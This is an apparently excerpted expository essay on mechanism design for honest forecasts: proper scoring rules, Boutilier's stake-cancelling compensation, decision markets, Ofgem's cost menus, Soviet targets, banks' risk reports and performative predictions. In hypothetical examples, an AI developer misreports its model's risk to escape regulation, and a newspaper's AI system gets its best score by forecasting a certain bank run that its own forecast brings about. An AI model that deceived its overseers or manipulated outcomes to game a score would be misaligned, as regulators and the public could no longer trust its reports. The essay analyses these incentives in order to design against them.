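The AI developer with 10 million dollars at stake can profit from lying under any ordinary scoring rule. It believes the probability is 30%, and the regulator acts on any report of 25% or more. Suppose the regulator pays k dollars times one minus the Brier score. A lie then reduces the developer's expected payment by k times the square of the gap between its report and its belief. A report just under 25% saves the developer 10 million dollars and reduces its expected payment by about k × 0.05², or 0.0025k dollars. The developer does better by reporting honestly only if k is above 4 billion.

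Even a k of 4 billion isn't enough if the developer believes 26%. It then has to move its report by only one point, which costs 0.0001k, so k would have to be 100 billion. At a belief of 25.1%, k would have to be 10 trillion. In general, the developer lies whenever its belief is between 25% and 25% plus √(10 million / k), and no finite k eliminates that range. With k at 1 billion, the range runs from 25% to 35%, and with k at 100 million, from 25% to 57%.

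A better choice of rule helps, but not enough. The V-shaped rule from the research on effort, with its point at 25%, makes the cost of crossing the threshold proportional to the distance between belief and threshold, instead of to its square. At a belief of 26%, a maximum payment of 750 million dollars is then enough to offset the gain from misreporting, compared with 100 billion under the Brier rule. At 25.1%, the required maximum under the V-shaped rule rises to 7.5 billion. Every proper rule with finite payments has this problem, because the cost of crossing the threshold approaches zero as the belief approaches the threshold, while the gain stays at 10 million.

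The regulator could recover most of its money by charging developers a fixed fee to take part, but developers would still be gambling on the outcome. With k at 4 billion, a developer that honestly reports 30% receives 2.04 billion dollars if the model crosses the threshold and 3.64 billion if it doesn't. That difference of 1.6 billion is 160 times the stake the scheme was meant to neutralise.

### Cancelling the stake

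Boutilier proposes to cancel the stake instead of outbidding it. In his model, the principal has a decision policy π, which turns each report r into a decision, such as "act at 25% or more". The reporter has a utility b for each combination of decision and outcome x. The principal sets a compensation rule C, which is a payment that depends on the report and the outcome. The reporter cares about the sum of the two, which Boutilier calls the net score:

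S(r, x) = C(r, x) + b(π(r), x)

Honesty is the best choice for every belief exactly when this net score is itself a proper score. Every compensation rule that works therefore has the form

C(r, x) = (any proper score for r and x) − b(π(r), x)

The developer's b is minus 10 million dollars if the regulator acts and zero if it doesn't. Subtracting b means the regulator pays an ordinary score, plus 10 million dollars whenever it acts. Suppose the score is a Brier payment of at most 1 million dollars. If the developer honestly reports 30%, it loses 10 million dollars to regulation, gets 10 million back and expects 790,000 from the score. If it reports 24%, it escapes regulation, gets no compensation and expects 786,400 from the score. The lie therefore loses 3,600 dollars in expectation, whereas without the compensation it would have gained nearly 10 million. Whatever the developer believes,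 misreporting would lose it money in expectation even if the score were scaled down, as long as the scale stayed positive.

The developer always wants the same decision, but some reporters' preferences depend on what they believe. In Boutilier's example, a division head estimates demand for a new product before the company decides whether to develop it. Suppose development is worth 6,000 dollars to the division head if demand is high and minus 4,000 if it is low. They want development whenever they think high demand is more than 40% likely. The company wants it only above 60%, so a division head who thinks high demand is 50% likely will exaggerate. Boutilier's simplest rule pays the reporter the difference between what their preferred decision would be worth to them and what the company's decision is worth to them, taking their report as their true belief when working out which decision they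 prefer. For reports between 40% and 60%, the company abandons the product, pays the division head 6,000 dollars if demand is high and collects 4,000 dollars from them if it is low. For all other reports it pays nothing. The division head can no longer gain by exaggerating, though this rule is only weakly proper unless the company adds a strictly proper score.

### What it costs to cancel a stake

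Paying developers 10 million dollars when they are regulated is partly perverse. The public would pay most often for the models that most worried their own makers, and developers who recover their losses have less reason to build models safe enough to escape regulation. The regulator could instead charge 10 million dollars whenever it does not act, which gives the same incentive to be honest. But the developer would then lose 10 million either way, so the threat of regulation still would not deter it. This problem arises because honest reporting requires the developer to be indifferent to which decision its report brings about, and that indifference removes the deterrent. One way to restore it is to fine the developer whenever a model crosses the threshold, whatever the forecast was. Since the report cannot change the fine, the fine gives the developer no reason to misreport.

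A developer who faces a charge may also prefer to report nothing. Boutilier distinguishes two conditions for taking part: weak participation, where an honest reporter never expects negative compensation, and strong participation, where it never does worse than it would have under its favourite decision. The strong condition matters if the developer thinks the regulator would leave it alone without a forecast, because staying silent is then worth 10 million dollars and the regulator has to match that. If the regulator acts on every model that arrives without a forecast, staying silent also costs 10 million, and the developer will report even with the charge.

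Boutilier doubts that full compensation is worth paying unless the reporter's stake is much smaller than the principal's. In a market where experts revise a shared forecast in turn, he also finds no way to avoid a subsidy that grows in proportion to the number of experts, even if they all want the same thing.

The most serious objection is that the principal has to know the stake. If asked, the developer would overstate its losses to get more compensation, though planners and regulators have sometimes got firms to reveal such figures by letting them choose from a menu of contracts. Suppose the regulator knows only that action would cost the developer between 8 and 12 million dollars, and pays 10 million. If the true cost is 12 million, the developer still saves 2 million by lying to avoid action. If it is 8 million, the developer makes 2 million from being regulated, so one that believes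 the probability is 23% has a reason to report 25%.

Boutilier shows that if the principal knows each of the reporter's utilities to within a range of width δ and bases the compensation on figures from those ranges, no lie can gain more than 2δ. The limit falls to δ if the principal always uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint. The curvature of the score then limits the size of the lie. With a Brier payment, if the possible gain is divided by k, the square root of the result is the most anyone will misreport by. In this example the gain is at most 2 million dollars, so with k at 1 billion the developer will misreport by at most 4.5 points, compared with 10 points when the regulator ignored the stake. Because of the square root, halving this limit requires knowing the stake four times as precisely. To hold the error to one point with k at 100 million, the regulator would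 have to know the stake to within 10,000 dollars.

The lies that are hardest to prevent do the least harm, because they occur near the threshold, where the principal is almost indifferent between its two decisions. Suppose acting costs the public $250 million and prevents $1 billion of harm if the model is dangerous, which is why the threshold is 25%. If the forecaster believes the probability of danger is 26%, failing to act costs the public $10 million on average. At 30%, it costs $50 million. An error of 4.5 points costs at most about $45 million. Boutilier adds that the score needs to be steep only near the threshold, since a lie elsewhere doesn't change the decision.

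### Forecasts about options that nobody takes

Boutilier assumes that the principal sees the outcome whatever it decides. This holds for rain, since the mayor can see whether it rained even after renting the hall. But a company that abandons a product will never learn how many people would have bought it. This makes honest forecasts harder to elicit, even from experts who have no stake in the decision.

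*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current public forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. The company will invest in whichever looks better, and it pays the expert for improving on the current forecast of the option it takes. If the expert is honest, the company picks wind and the expert earns nothing, having left the wind forecast unchanged. If the expert corrects the solar figure but claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point.

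The payment in this example comes from the economist Hanson's 1999 proposal for decision markets. In this kind of prediction market, participants take turns revising a public forecast, and once the outcome is known, each is paid for how much they improved it. A decision market runs one such market for each option and cancels those for the options not taken. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that traders could gain from misreporting in a decision market. Chen and Kash recount the 2010 example in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (2011). The market puts one option's chance of success at 80% and the other's at 30%, and a trader believes the true figures are 80% and 75%. Correcting the second figure to 75% earns nothing, because the company will still take the first option and the second option's market will be cancelled. Raising it to 81% gets the second option chosen, and the trader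 is paid for most of the correction. Later traders with the same beliefs gain nothing by lowering the figure to 75%, so the market can continue to favour the wrong option.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty strictly best only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Otherwise, two experts could disagree only about an option that the principal will certainly not take. Any given report would earn both of them the same expected score, so the same report would be best for both, but it couldn't be honest for both because their beliefs differ.

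A principal that chooses at random must also divide each score by the probability with which it chose the option, or forecasters can still gain by misreporting. Chen and Kash describe a market without this correction, which picks each of two options with a probability proportional to its forecast chance of success. Under the scoring rule they examine, a trader who agrees with the market's forecasts of 80% and 70% does best by changing both to 75%, so the principal can't see which option is better. Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If every question has some chance of being marked, and those less likely to be marked count for proportionally more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

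Suppose the energy company chooses the better-looking option 95% of the time and the worse-looking one 5% of the time, and multiplies the score by 20 when it chooses the worse-looking one. The expert's average score is then the same as if the company had tried both options and scored both forecasts. An honest report still earns 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar figure. An expert who claims that wind has no chance is penalized 0.32 points and ends up with a net loss.

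The drawback is that the principal must sometimes choose an option it believes is wrong. It can make this rare, but if an option has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being chosen, its score is multiplied by 1,000, and someone has to be able to pay that amount. The principal will also be tempted to ignore the lottery once it has read the forecasts. An energy company might accept a random choice, but a regulator could hardly license a model it thought dangerous because of a random draw. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, make the payments easier to manage, though the principal must still choose at random. Their traders buy contracts that pay one dollar divided by the option's probability, so the purchase price covers the most a trader can lose.

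Other designs avoid the lottery under extra assumptions. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking for forecasts of an observable proxy for each option's consequences. The proxy might be wind speed at the site, which the company can measure whether or not it builds turbines. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), the reporters answer simultaneously. Under certain conditions, each reporter's uncertainty about the others' answers, and therefore about the decision, serves the same purpose as the lottery.

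Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, uses two experts and rewards each with their own score minus the other's. If both are honest and agree, each gets zero whichever option the principal takes, so neither gains by steering the choice. The principal takes the option with the most attractive forecast from either expert. If one expert gave wind a falsely low forecast, the company would still choose it because of the other's honest 40%, and the liar would have the worse score. The guarantee requires the two experts to hold the same beliefs. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) summarises the result as making honesty strictly best for the chosen option and only harmless for the others. In a toy environment, Hudson found that training on this zero-sum objective made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulation that the agents had learned earlier. However, the method doesn't cancel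 a stake in the decision, so two developers who both want to avoid regulation could both report 24% and still each get a score of zero.

### Giving the expert a share

A principal who needs only a good recommendation can ask the expert to name the best option and forecast the result of that option alone. The principal follows the advice, so the forecast can always be checked against what happens. The natural payment, a Brier score for the forecast, rewards the expert for recommending whatever is easiest to predict, as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Decision Scoring Rules*. If the best option could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability and a bad option leads to certain ruin, an honest forecast earns an expected score of 1/4 for the best option and 1 for the bad one.

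Apart from degenerate cases, the only payments that work are provably equivalent to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's return. An expert who owns shares wants the project to do well and so recommends the best option. If the principal sells the shares at rising prices, the principal can also infer from the number bought how well the expert expects the project to do.

For example, suppose each share pays one dollar per million dollars of profit, and the price rises steadily from zero so that the fortieth share costs about 40 dollars. An expert who expects a profit of 40 million from the best option will buy 40 shares. They cost 800 dollars in all and pay 1,600 on average, for a gain of 800. Buying 50 would reduce the expected gain to 750. Recommending a second option with an expected profit of 30 million would reduce it to 450 at most. In general, an expert who expects a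 profit of μ million and buys m shares expects to gain

mμ − m²/2

which is highest at m = μ. When the only outcomes are success and failure, this is the quadratic rule that Othman and Sandholm had found, apart from a factor of two.

The principal can reliably learn only the expected return on the recommended option. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any additional reward for accurately predicting the spread of outcomes, or the chance of a particular disaster, would distort the recommendation. When there are several experts, none may bet against the project, because an expert who would profit from its failure has a reason to recommend the project. This rules out much of what makes ordinary markets informative. The principal also cannot pay experts according to how much they change its mind, so an expert whose information proves useless still expects to be paid. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest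 setting payments in advance, based on how much the principal would pay to learn what each expert knows.

These results assume that the expert cares only about the payment. If the expert also has an outside stake, the share has to be large. Suppose the AI developer bears a tenth of the public's losses, which are 250 million dollars if the regulator acts and 1 billion if harm occurs that regulation would have prevented. If the regulator acts, the developer loses 25 million plus the 10 million that regulation costs it directly. If the regulator doesn't act, the developer expects to lose 100 million times the chance of harm. It will recommend action only when that chance is above 35%, although the public benefits from action above 25%. If the developer bore all of the public's losses, its threshold would be 26%, and if it bore a hundredth of them, it would never recommend action.

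### Softer remedies

A principal who can neither measure the stake nor share the losses can still make lying less profitable by smoothing the threshold for action. Much of the difficulty comes from the jump at 25%, where a tiny change in the report is worth 10 million dollars. The regulator could instead make the chance of action rise evenly from zero at a report of 15% to certainty at 35%. Each point of understatement would then save the developer 500,000 dollars on average. With k at 1 billion, a developer who believes the probability is 30% would do best by reporting 27.5%, instead of just under 25% with the sharp threshold. The regulator would act with a probability of 62.5%, and the public's expected loss from inaction would fall from 50 million dollars to about 19 million.

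Boutilier suggests that a smoothed policy can produce full honesty if the score is curved enough. A Brier payment can't quite achieve this, because the gain from a small lie is proportional to its size while the loss is proportional to the square of its size, so a developer always gains by shading a little. But in the middle of the range, every developer with the same stake shades by the same 2.5 points, and a regulator who knows the stake can add them back. Another drawback of smoothing is that the regulator will sometimes act at 20% and fail to act at 30%. The regulator could avoid this randomness by scaling its demands to the reported risk, for example by requiring more testing when the risk is higher, provided that the developer's costs rise just as evenly.

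Hiding the policy has a similar effect. If the developer thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 15% and 35%, it faces the same odds as under the smoothed policy and shades its forecast by the same amount, while the regulator can still apply its real threshold exactly. But developers learn something about the threshold from each decision, and after a few they will have a good idea where it is. Secrecy works better with compensation. Boutilier notes that the principal can announce the net score and promise to subtract whatever the reporter gains from the eventual decision. The reporter then doesn't need to know the policy beforehand and only has to be able to check afterwards which decision the principal took.

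The simplest remedy is to ask somebody else. Boutilier advises principals to look for reporters who want the same decisions as they do, who have little at stake, or whom they can compel to answer, and he thinks outside consultants usually have little at stake. Keeping lies within ten points of the threshold takes a payment scale of $1 billion for the developer, but only $100,000 for an evaluator with $1,000 at stake. However, the developer is worth asking because of what it knows. An honest outsider who hasn't seen the developer's test results might put the risk at 15%, and the regulator would then fail to act, just as it would have after a lie.

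## Contract menus, budgets and bank risk reports

Some planners, regulators and bank supervisors have had to ask for forecasts from firms that gain by misreporting, and have built a reward for honesty into those firms' budgets or contracts.

In the Soviet Union, planners used to set each enterprise's output target after consulting its manager, and paid a bonus for beating it. Managers therefore had a reason to claim that output would be low. A reform that began in 1971 let the enterprise choose its own target and tied the bonus to the choice. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analysed the scheme. Planners first announced a tentative target and a bonus for meeting it. The enterprise could then raise or lower the target, and the bonus rose or fell by b for each unit. At the end of the year the enterprise gained a for each unit above its chosen target and lost c for each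 unit below, with a less than b and b less than c. If T is the chosen target and y the actual output, the bonus is a constant plus

bT + a(y − T) if y is at least T

bT − c(T − y) if y is below T

Consider a manager who raises the target by one unit. This adds b to the planned bonus. If output ends up above the target, one unit fewer counts as surplus, so the manager gains b − a overall. If output falls short, the shortfall is one unit larger, and the manager loses c − b overall. Let F be the probability that output falls short. Raising the target pays as long as (b − a)(1 − F) is greater than (c − b)F, so the best target is the one at which

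F = (b − a)/(c − a)

The manager's best target is therefore a quantile, the level that output has probability F of falling below. If a, b and c are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, F is 0.3/0.6, or one half, so the best target is the median.

Suppose a tractor factory's manager thinks output is equally likely to be 80, 90, 100, 110 or 120 tractors, and the rates are in thousands of roubles. Without the constant, the expected bonus is 46,400 roubles for a target of 100, 45,800 for a target of 90 or 110, and 44,000 for a target of 80 or 120. This is because the formula is equivalent to 500 roubles for every tractor built, minus 300 for every tractor by which output misses the target in either direction. The manager no longer gains from a low target, and the penalty for missing works as a scoring rule for the median.

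Planners can get safer targets by raising c. Raising it to 3.2 lowers F to 10%, so managers promise an output they expect to reach nine times in ten. Weitzman shows that b should reflect the value of a unit promised in advance, a the value of an unexpected extra unit, and c the cost of a shortfall, which is high for raw materials that other factories depend on. He found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously worked out the rates. Their rules required a to be at least 30% below b and c at least 30% above it, and at exactly those limits the best target is the median.

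A manager who dislikes risk will choose a lower target than the formula implies. The scheme also reveals only one point of the distribution. If the tractor factory's worst case were 20 tractors instead of 80, the best target would still be 100, and planners would not learn that output could fall as low as 20.

IBM Brazil used a similar scheme for its sales staff, as Jacob Gonik described in 1978. Staff forecast their own sales and earned the most by setting a high forecast and meeting it.

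### The ratchet effect

The formula rewards honesty within a single year, but planners also use this year's results to set next year's terms. Suppose the tractor factory has promised 100 tractors and finds that it can build 110. The ten extra tractors earn it 2,000 roubles. If planners respond by raising next year's tentative target by ten, without raising the bonus for meeting it, the factory loses 5,000 roubles next year whatever target it then chooses, and another 5,000 in each later year that the higher tentative target stands. The manager therefore does better to stop at 100. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

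Soviet planners tried to weaken managers' incentive to hold back by fixing the tentative targets and rates for five years in advance. Weitzman thought this made the problem much less acute. But the authorities had altered earlier schemes to even out bonuses between enterprises, and a manager who expected them to do so again would still hold back. Weitzman left open whether the reform worked in practice, and some enterprises reportedly had trouble understanding it.

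### A menu for network companies

Weitzman also suggested using the formula in government contracts, with cost in place of output, so that a firm building an experimental reactor, for example, would reveal its best cost estimate at the start. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, later used a related scheme for the companies that own gas pipes and power lines. These companies are monopolies, so Ofgem sets each one a multi-year spending allowance that customers pay for. A company that spends less than its allowance keeps part of the saving, so it gains from inflating its forecast if that leads to a larger allowance.

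From 2004, Ofgem used a menu of contracts that it later called the information quality incentive. A company chose its contract by submitting a spending forecast, which Ofgem compared with its own estimate of what an efficient company would spend. The company's allowance was three quarters of Ofgem's estimate plus a quarter of the company's forecast. A higher forecast therefore raised the allowance, but it also reduced the company's share of any saving and either lowered its upfront payment or increased its upfront penalty.

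The table shows part of the menu that Ofgem used for local electricity networks in 2014, as printed in the Competition and Markets Authority's *British Gas Trading Limited* (2015). Ofgem's own estimate is 100, and the amounts are in millions of pounds.

| Company's forecast | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | 97.5 | 100 | 102.5 | 105 | 107.5 |
| Share of any saving or overspend | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
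| Upfront payment | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | −1.8 | −3.9 |
| Total reward if it spends 100 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Total reward if it spends 110 | −5.1 | −4.3 | −4.1 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Total reward if it spends 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | −9.3 | −9.6 |

In each of the last three rows, the reward is highest where the forecast equals the spending. A company that forecasts 120 and spends 100 saves £5 million against its allowance. It keeps half of that, £2.5 million, but pays a £1.8 million penalty, which leaves £0.7 million. If it had forecast 100, it would have saved nothing against its allowance but received £1.7 million upfront.

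The menu is a form of proper scoring rule, since each column's reward falls in a straight line as spending rises, like the tangents described earlier. The company therefore does best to forecast the mean of its distribution, whereas the Soviet formula elicits a quantile. As with the Brier score, the penalty for a small lie is small. On a budget of £100 million, a forecast £20 million too high costs the company £1 million, and one £10 million too high costs £250,000.

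### Why the forecasts stayed high

These penalties are small, and those in some other sectors were even smaller. In a gas distribution example from Ofgem's workshop slides, *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million received £12.1 million, only £0.3 million less than an accurate forecast would have earned it. The slides also show that companies' forecasts for the eight-year period then under way exceeded their expected spending by up to 23% in some groups.

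Some of that gap was real efficiency or luck. The consultancy CEPA's *Review of the RIIO Framework and RIIO-1 Performance* (2018), written for Ofgem, found that most companies were underspending while generally improving their service, and that part of their extra profit came from input prices rising less than expected. Ofgem could not know what companies would have forecast without the menu, but its *RIIO-2 Framework Consultation* (2018) found little evidence that the menu had done enough to make them submit their best estimates. Utility Week quoted Ofgem as saying it was "very hard to conclude that the IQI was effective".

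The menu rewards honesty only if the company's forecast cannot influence Ofgem's own estimate, and in practice it could. In the table, each extra £1 million on Ofgem's estimate is worth about £620,000 to a company that expects to spend £100 million. Forecasting £10 million too high costs the company £250,000, so it gains if the exaggeration raises Ofgem's estimate by more than about £400,000, or 4% of the exaggeration. If Ofgem's estimate rose by a tenth of any exaggeration, the company would gain most by inflating its forecast by about 13%. Ofgem suspected that companies had reasoned this way. CEPA thought the problem was worst for the long-distance transmission networks, because Ofgem had few similar companies to compare them with and had to build its estimate from the companies' own proposed projects.

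Ofgem also thought that some managers cared more about beating a target than about maximising profit, and a high forecast makes the target easier to beat. Companies complained that the menu was hard to understand.

Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) dropped it for the next round of price controls, mainly because Ofgem's view of costs was not independent enough. Ofgem now based each company's share of savings on how confident it was that it could estimate the company's costs independently. A separate Business Plan Incentive rewarded good plans and penalised poor ones. Oxera's *RIIO-ED2 framework decision* describes a similar change for local electricity networks, and Oxera (2025) lists the Business Plan Incentive among the terms of the latest controls. Ofgem had largely stopped trying to make honest cost forecasts profitable and was relying on its own estimates where it could.

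The water regulator Ofwat also dropped its menu, after the competition authority refused to apply it to one company and doubted that it did much to improve accuracy. Under Ofwat's replacement, a company that expected to spend 10% more than Ofwat's estimate would lose 6% of that estimate if it forecast this honestly, but only 5% if it forecast spending 20% less than the estimate. CEPA objected that this rewarded low forecasts instead of honest ones.

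Ofgem had also changed its terms after seeing the forecasts. It had promised that electricity companies whose forecasts matched its estimate would break even, but it then cut its estimate so far that none of the companies still under review would have earned a reward. To restore some rewards, it moved the break-even point to 2.9% above its estimate, at a cost to customers of about £290 million. British Gas, which buys the networks' services, appealed, arguing that the change came too late to improve the forecasts and would teach companies to expect leniency next time. Ofgem replied that without the rewards, companies would stop providing good information. The competition authority accepted that Ofgem could make some adjustment but partly upheld the appeal. Its decision cut the companies' revenue by about £105 million, according to Oxera's *Electricity distribution*. Moving the break-even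 point affects how far companies trust the next menu, even though the same forecast still pays best.

### Banks' own risk figures

Banks that trade on financial markets must hold capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Regulators let large banks use their own models to estimate how much they might lose, usually measured as value at risk. A bank's one-day value at risk at the 99% level is the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100, so it is a quantile, like the Soviet manager's target. Under rules dating from 1996, a bank had to hold capital of at least three times its ten-day value at risk at the same level. Capital is expensive, so a bank gains by reporting a low figure.

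Supervisors backtest the reported value at risk by counting exceptions, the days on which losses exceeded it, over the last 250 trading days. A bank that reports accurately should expect 2.5 exceptions. A bank with up to four is in the green zone, where the multiplier stays at 3. A bank with five to nine is in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rises with each exception. A bank with ten or more is in the red zone, where the multiplier is 4.

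This test cannot reliably detect moderate underreporting of risk. Suppose a bank's losses exceed its reported figure on 2% of days instead of 1%. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, the figure is about 12% too low, and so is the bank's capital. The bank still has a 44% chance of finishing the year in the green zone. A bank that reports accurately has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck.

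The multiplier also does little to deter large lies. It can rise by only a third, so a bank that reported half its true value at risk would hold two thirds of the capital required if it reported honestly, even in the red zone. Such a bank has to fear the supervisor's scrutiny instead.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tests whether banks under-report their risk when they are short of capital, using 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk, but its losses should still exceed that figure (an "exception") on only 1% of days, or about 0.63 times a quarter. If exceptions become more frequent after a bank's capital falls, greater risk-taking alone cannot explain the increase.

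Banks overstated their risk in calm years and understated it during the financial crisis. They averaged 0.09 exceptions per quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 afterwards. The overall average of 0.54 looks consistent with honest reporting because it combines these periods. To separate deliberate underreporting from the effects of market turmoil, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, more than twice the overall average. The link was stronger for banks with larger trading businesses, after poor stock returns, and when the whole financial system was under stress.

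A bank's model might also fail for reasons other than misreporting just when its capital is low. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, whereas a bank that has just crossed the line already faces much of the extra scrutiny and has less to lose from another. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. This comparison isn't conclusive, because a bank with a bad model would tend to have more exceptions in both quarters, but it is hard to see why model quality would drop so sharply at a line that regulators drew. The banks' reported figures also responded less to recent market volatility when their capital was low, which suggests one way they understated their risk.

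*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found the same pattern in ordinary lending. When several banks share a loan, each estimates the loan's risk separately, and banks with less capital gave lower estimates. The gap was wider for large, risky and opaque loans. These banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in loan prices, so regulators could not recover all the lost information by adding a fixed correction.

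The Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, has since changed the measure. Its 2019 standard for market risk, which countries have adopted on different timetables, bases capital on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. This makes it harder to hide very large losses beyond the quantile. But Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, explains that no scoring rule can make honesty optimal when a bank reports expected shortfall alone, although one can if the bank also reports value at risk. Supervisors still backtest value at risk at the 99% level over a year, now with a multiplier between 1.5 and 2. They also test individual trading desks, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must use the regulator's standard formula instead of the bank's model. In addition, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine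 its capital requirement, cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give.

### What the schemes need

Misreporting is much easier to detect when outcomes are frequent. A bank's daily risk figure produces 250 results a year, and even then a 12% understatement is hard to tell from bad luck. A forecaster who gave one such figure a year would need 250 years to provide as much evidence. A network company produces only one result per price control, and Ofgem has already paid out on the forecast by then.

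The money at stake in the score must also outweigh anything else the forecaster can gain by misreporting. Ofgem's penalties were too small to offset what a firm could gain by influencing Ofgem's estimate even slightly. Timing also matters, because a bank that under-reports its risk saves capital now and may pay a penalty several quarters later. Under-reporting is most attractive to a bank that is short of capital, so a penalty large enough in normal times can fail in a crisis.

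Finally, all three principals had the power to impose their terms. The Soviet reform was compulsory, network companies need a licence, and banks need permission to use their own models. Without that power, a company that expected to spend 10% more than Ofgem's estimate would have refused the menu, because even its best forecast lost it £4.1 million. But a principal that can impose terms can usually change them too, and reporters who expect this will distort their forecasts or hold back their results to influence the next terms.

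## Forecasters who can change the outcome

McCarthy's 1956 description of proper scoring rules assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes this assumption and argues that it often fails in practice. It fails when a forecaster can act after forecasting, as when a programmer predicts a late product and then works slowly. It also fails when the forecast itself changes the outcome, as when a newspaper predicts a bank run and its readers withdraw their money.

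### Working to the forecast

*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies a company that wants to know when an employee will finish a task. Suppose that at full speed a programmer needs 8, 10 or 12 days with equal probability, and that the company pays 100 dollars minus the square of the error in days. An honest forecast of day 10 earns 97.33 dollars on average. A programmer who forecasts day 12 and holds back finished work until then always earns 100 dollars. The company gets a perfect forecast but waits an average of two extra days for its software.

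The remedy is a proper score that also falls with every day the task takes. If r is the forecast and x is the day on which the programmer finishes, one such payment is

400 − 40x + 2rx − r²

Each day of delay costs the programmer 40 − 2r dollars, or 20 dollars if the forecast was day 10. This cost stays positive as long as no task can take more than 20 days. The table compares average payments in dollars.

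| Programmer's choice | Squared-error payment | Payment that falls with time |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast day 10, work at full speed | 97.33 | 100 |
| Forecast day 12, work at full speed | 93.33 | 96 |
| Forecast day 12, hold the work until then | 100 | 64 |

The new payment is linear in x, so only the average finishing time matters and a more predictable one earns nothing extra. Bacon and colleagues also consider a manager who makes the forecast after talking to the programmer. Under badly chosen scores, the two can gain by agreeing on a late date and then meeting it exactly. Paying both by the new kind of score removes this gain. These results assume that the programmer doesn't mind working at full speed, so the score only has to avoid rewarding delay.

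Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives nobody a reason to act against the principal's interests. They warn that a prediction market on terrorist attacks may encourage terrorism, and that a company's market on its own product launch may encourage sabotage. The US Congress shut down a proposed market over the fear that it would encourage terrorism, according to Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*.

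If the principal wants an event to happen, a principal-aligned rule must pay at least as much when it happens as when it doesn't, whatever the report. A Brier payment of up to one dollar fails this test for reports below 50%. A forecaster who reports a 20% chance that a product launch will succeed gets 36 cents if it succeeds and 96 cents if it fails. The company can fix this by adding a dollar whenever the launch succeeds, though this doubles the largest possible payment. Honesty remains the best choice because the extra dollar doesn't depend on the report.

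Shi and colleagues show that with n reporters, a principal-aligned mechanism can cost the principal on the order of n times as much as one without this protection. An ordinary prediction market is cheap because it pays each trader only for improving on the previous forecast, so the total depends on just the first and last forecasts. Suppose the market starts at 80% for a successful launch, with Brier payments of up to one dollar. The principal can lose at most 64 cents, however many people trade. But a trader who lowers the forecast to 60% is betting on failure, winning 28 cents if the launch fails and losing 12 cents if it succeeds.

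To cancel any such bet, the principal has to promise the trader 1.60 dollars if the launch succeeds. It must promise this to every trader, because a bonus only for those who lower the forecast would distort their reports. Nobody then gains from failure, but the principal has to fund all the bets on success because no trader will take the other side. If a hundred people trade while the forecast stays near 80%, a successful launch costs the principal about 160 dollars. An entry fee of 1.28 dollars would recover the expected cost, but it would keep out people with bad news, because anyone who believed the chance was below 80% would expect to lose money by taking part.

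Ordinary pay may make this protection unnecessary. Di and colleagues model two employees who trade on the success of their own project while deciding each week how hard to work. If hard work brings neither a net cost nor a net reward, they may slack and misreport. If their employer's reward for hard work falls within a suitable range, they work hard, as they would have without the market, and report honestly. If hard work has a net cost, they slack but can still report honestly.

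### Forecasts that come true because people read them

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that change the outcome by themselves, which researchers call performative. In their example, a newspaper's AI system publishes a probability r that a bank will suffer a run. Readers react, and the actual probability becomes

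f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

If the system publishes 30%, the actual chance is about 25%. A forecast is self-confirming if it equals the chance that results from publishing it, or f(r) = r. Here the self-confirming forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues call them fixed points and treat them as the honest answers, because the system could publish any of them and still believe it. The table gives the expected Brier score (lower is better) for these three forecasts and two others.

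| Published chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The system gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes one very likely. The expected Brier score has two parts:

(r − f)² + f(1 − f)

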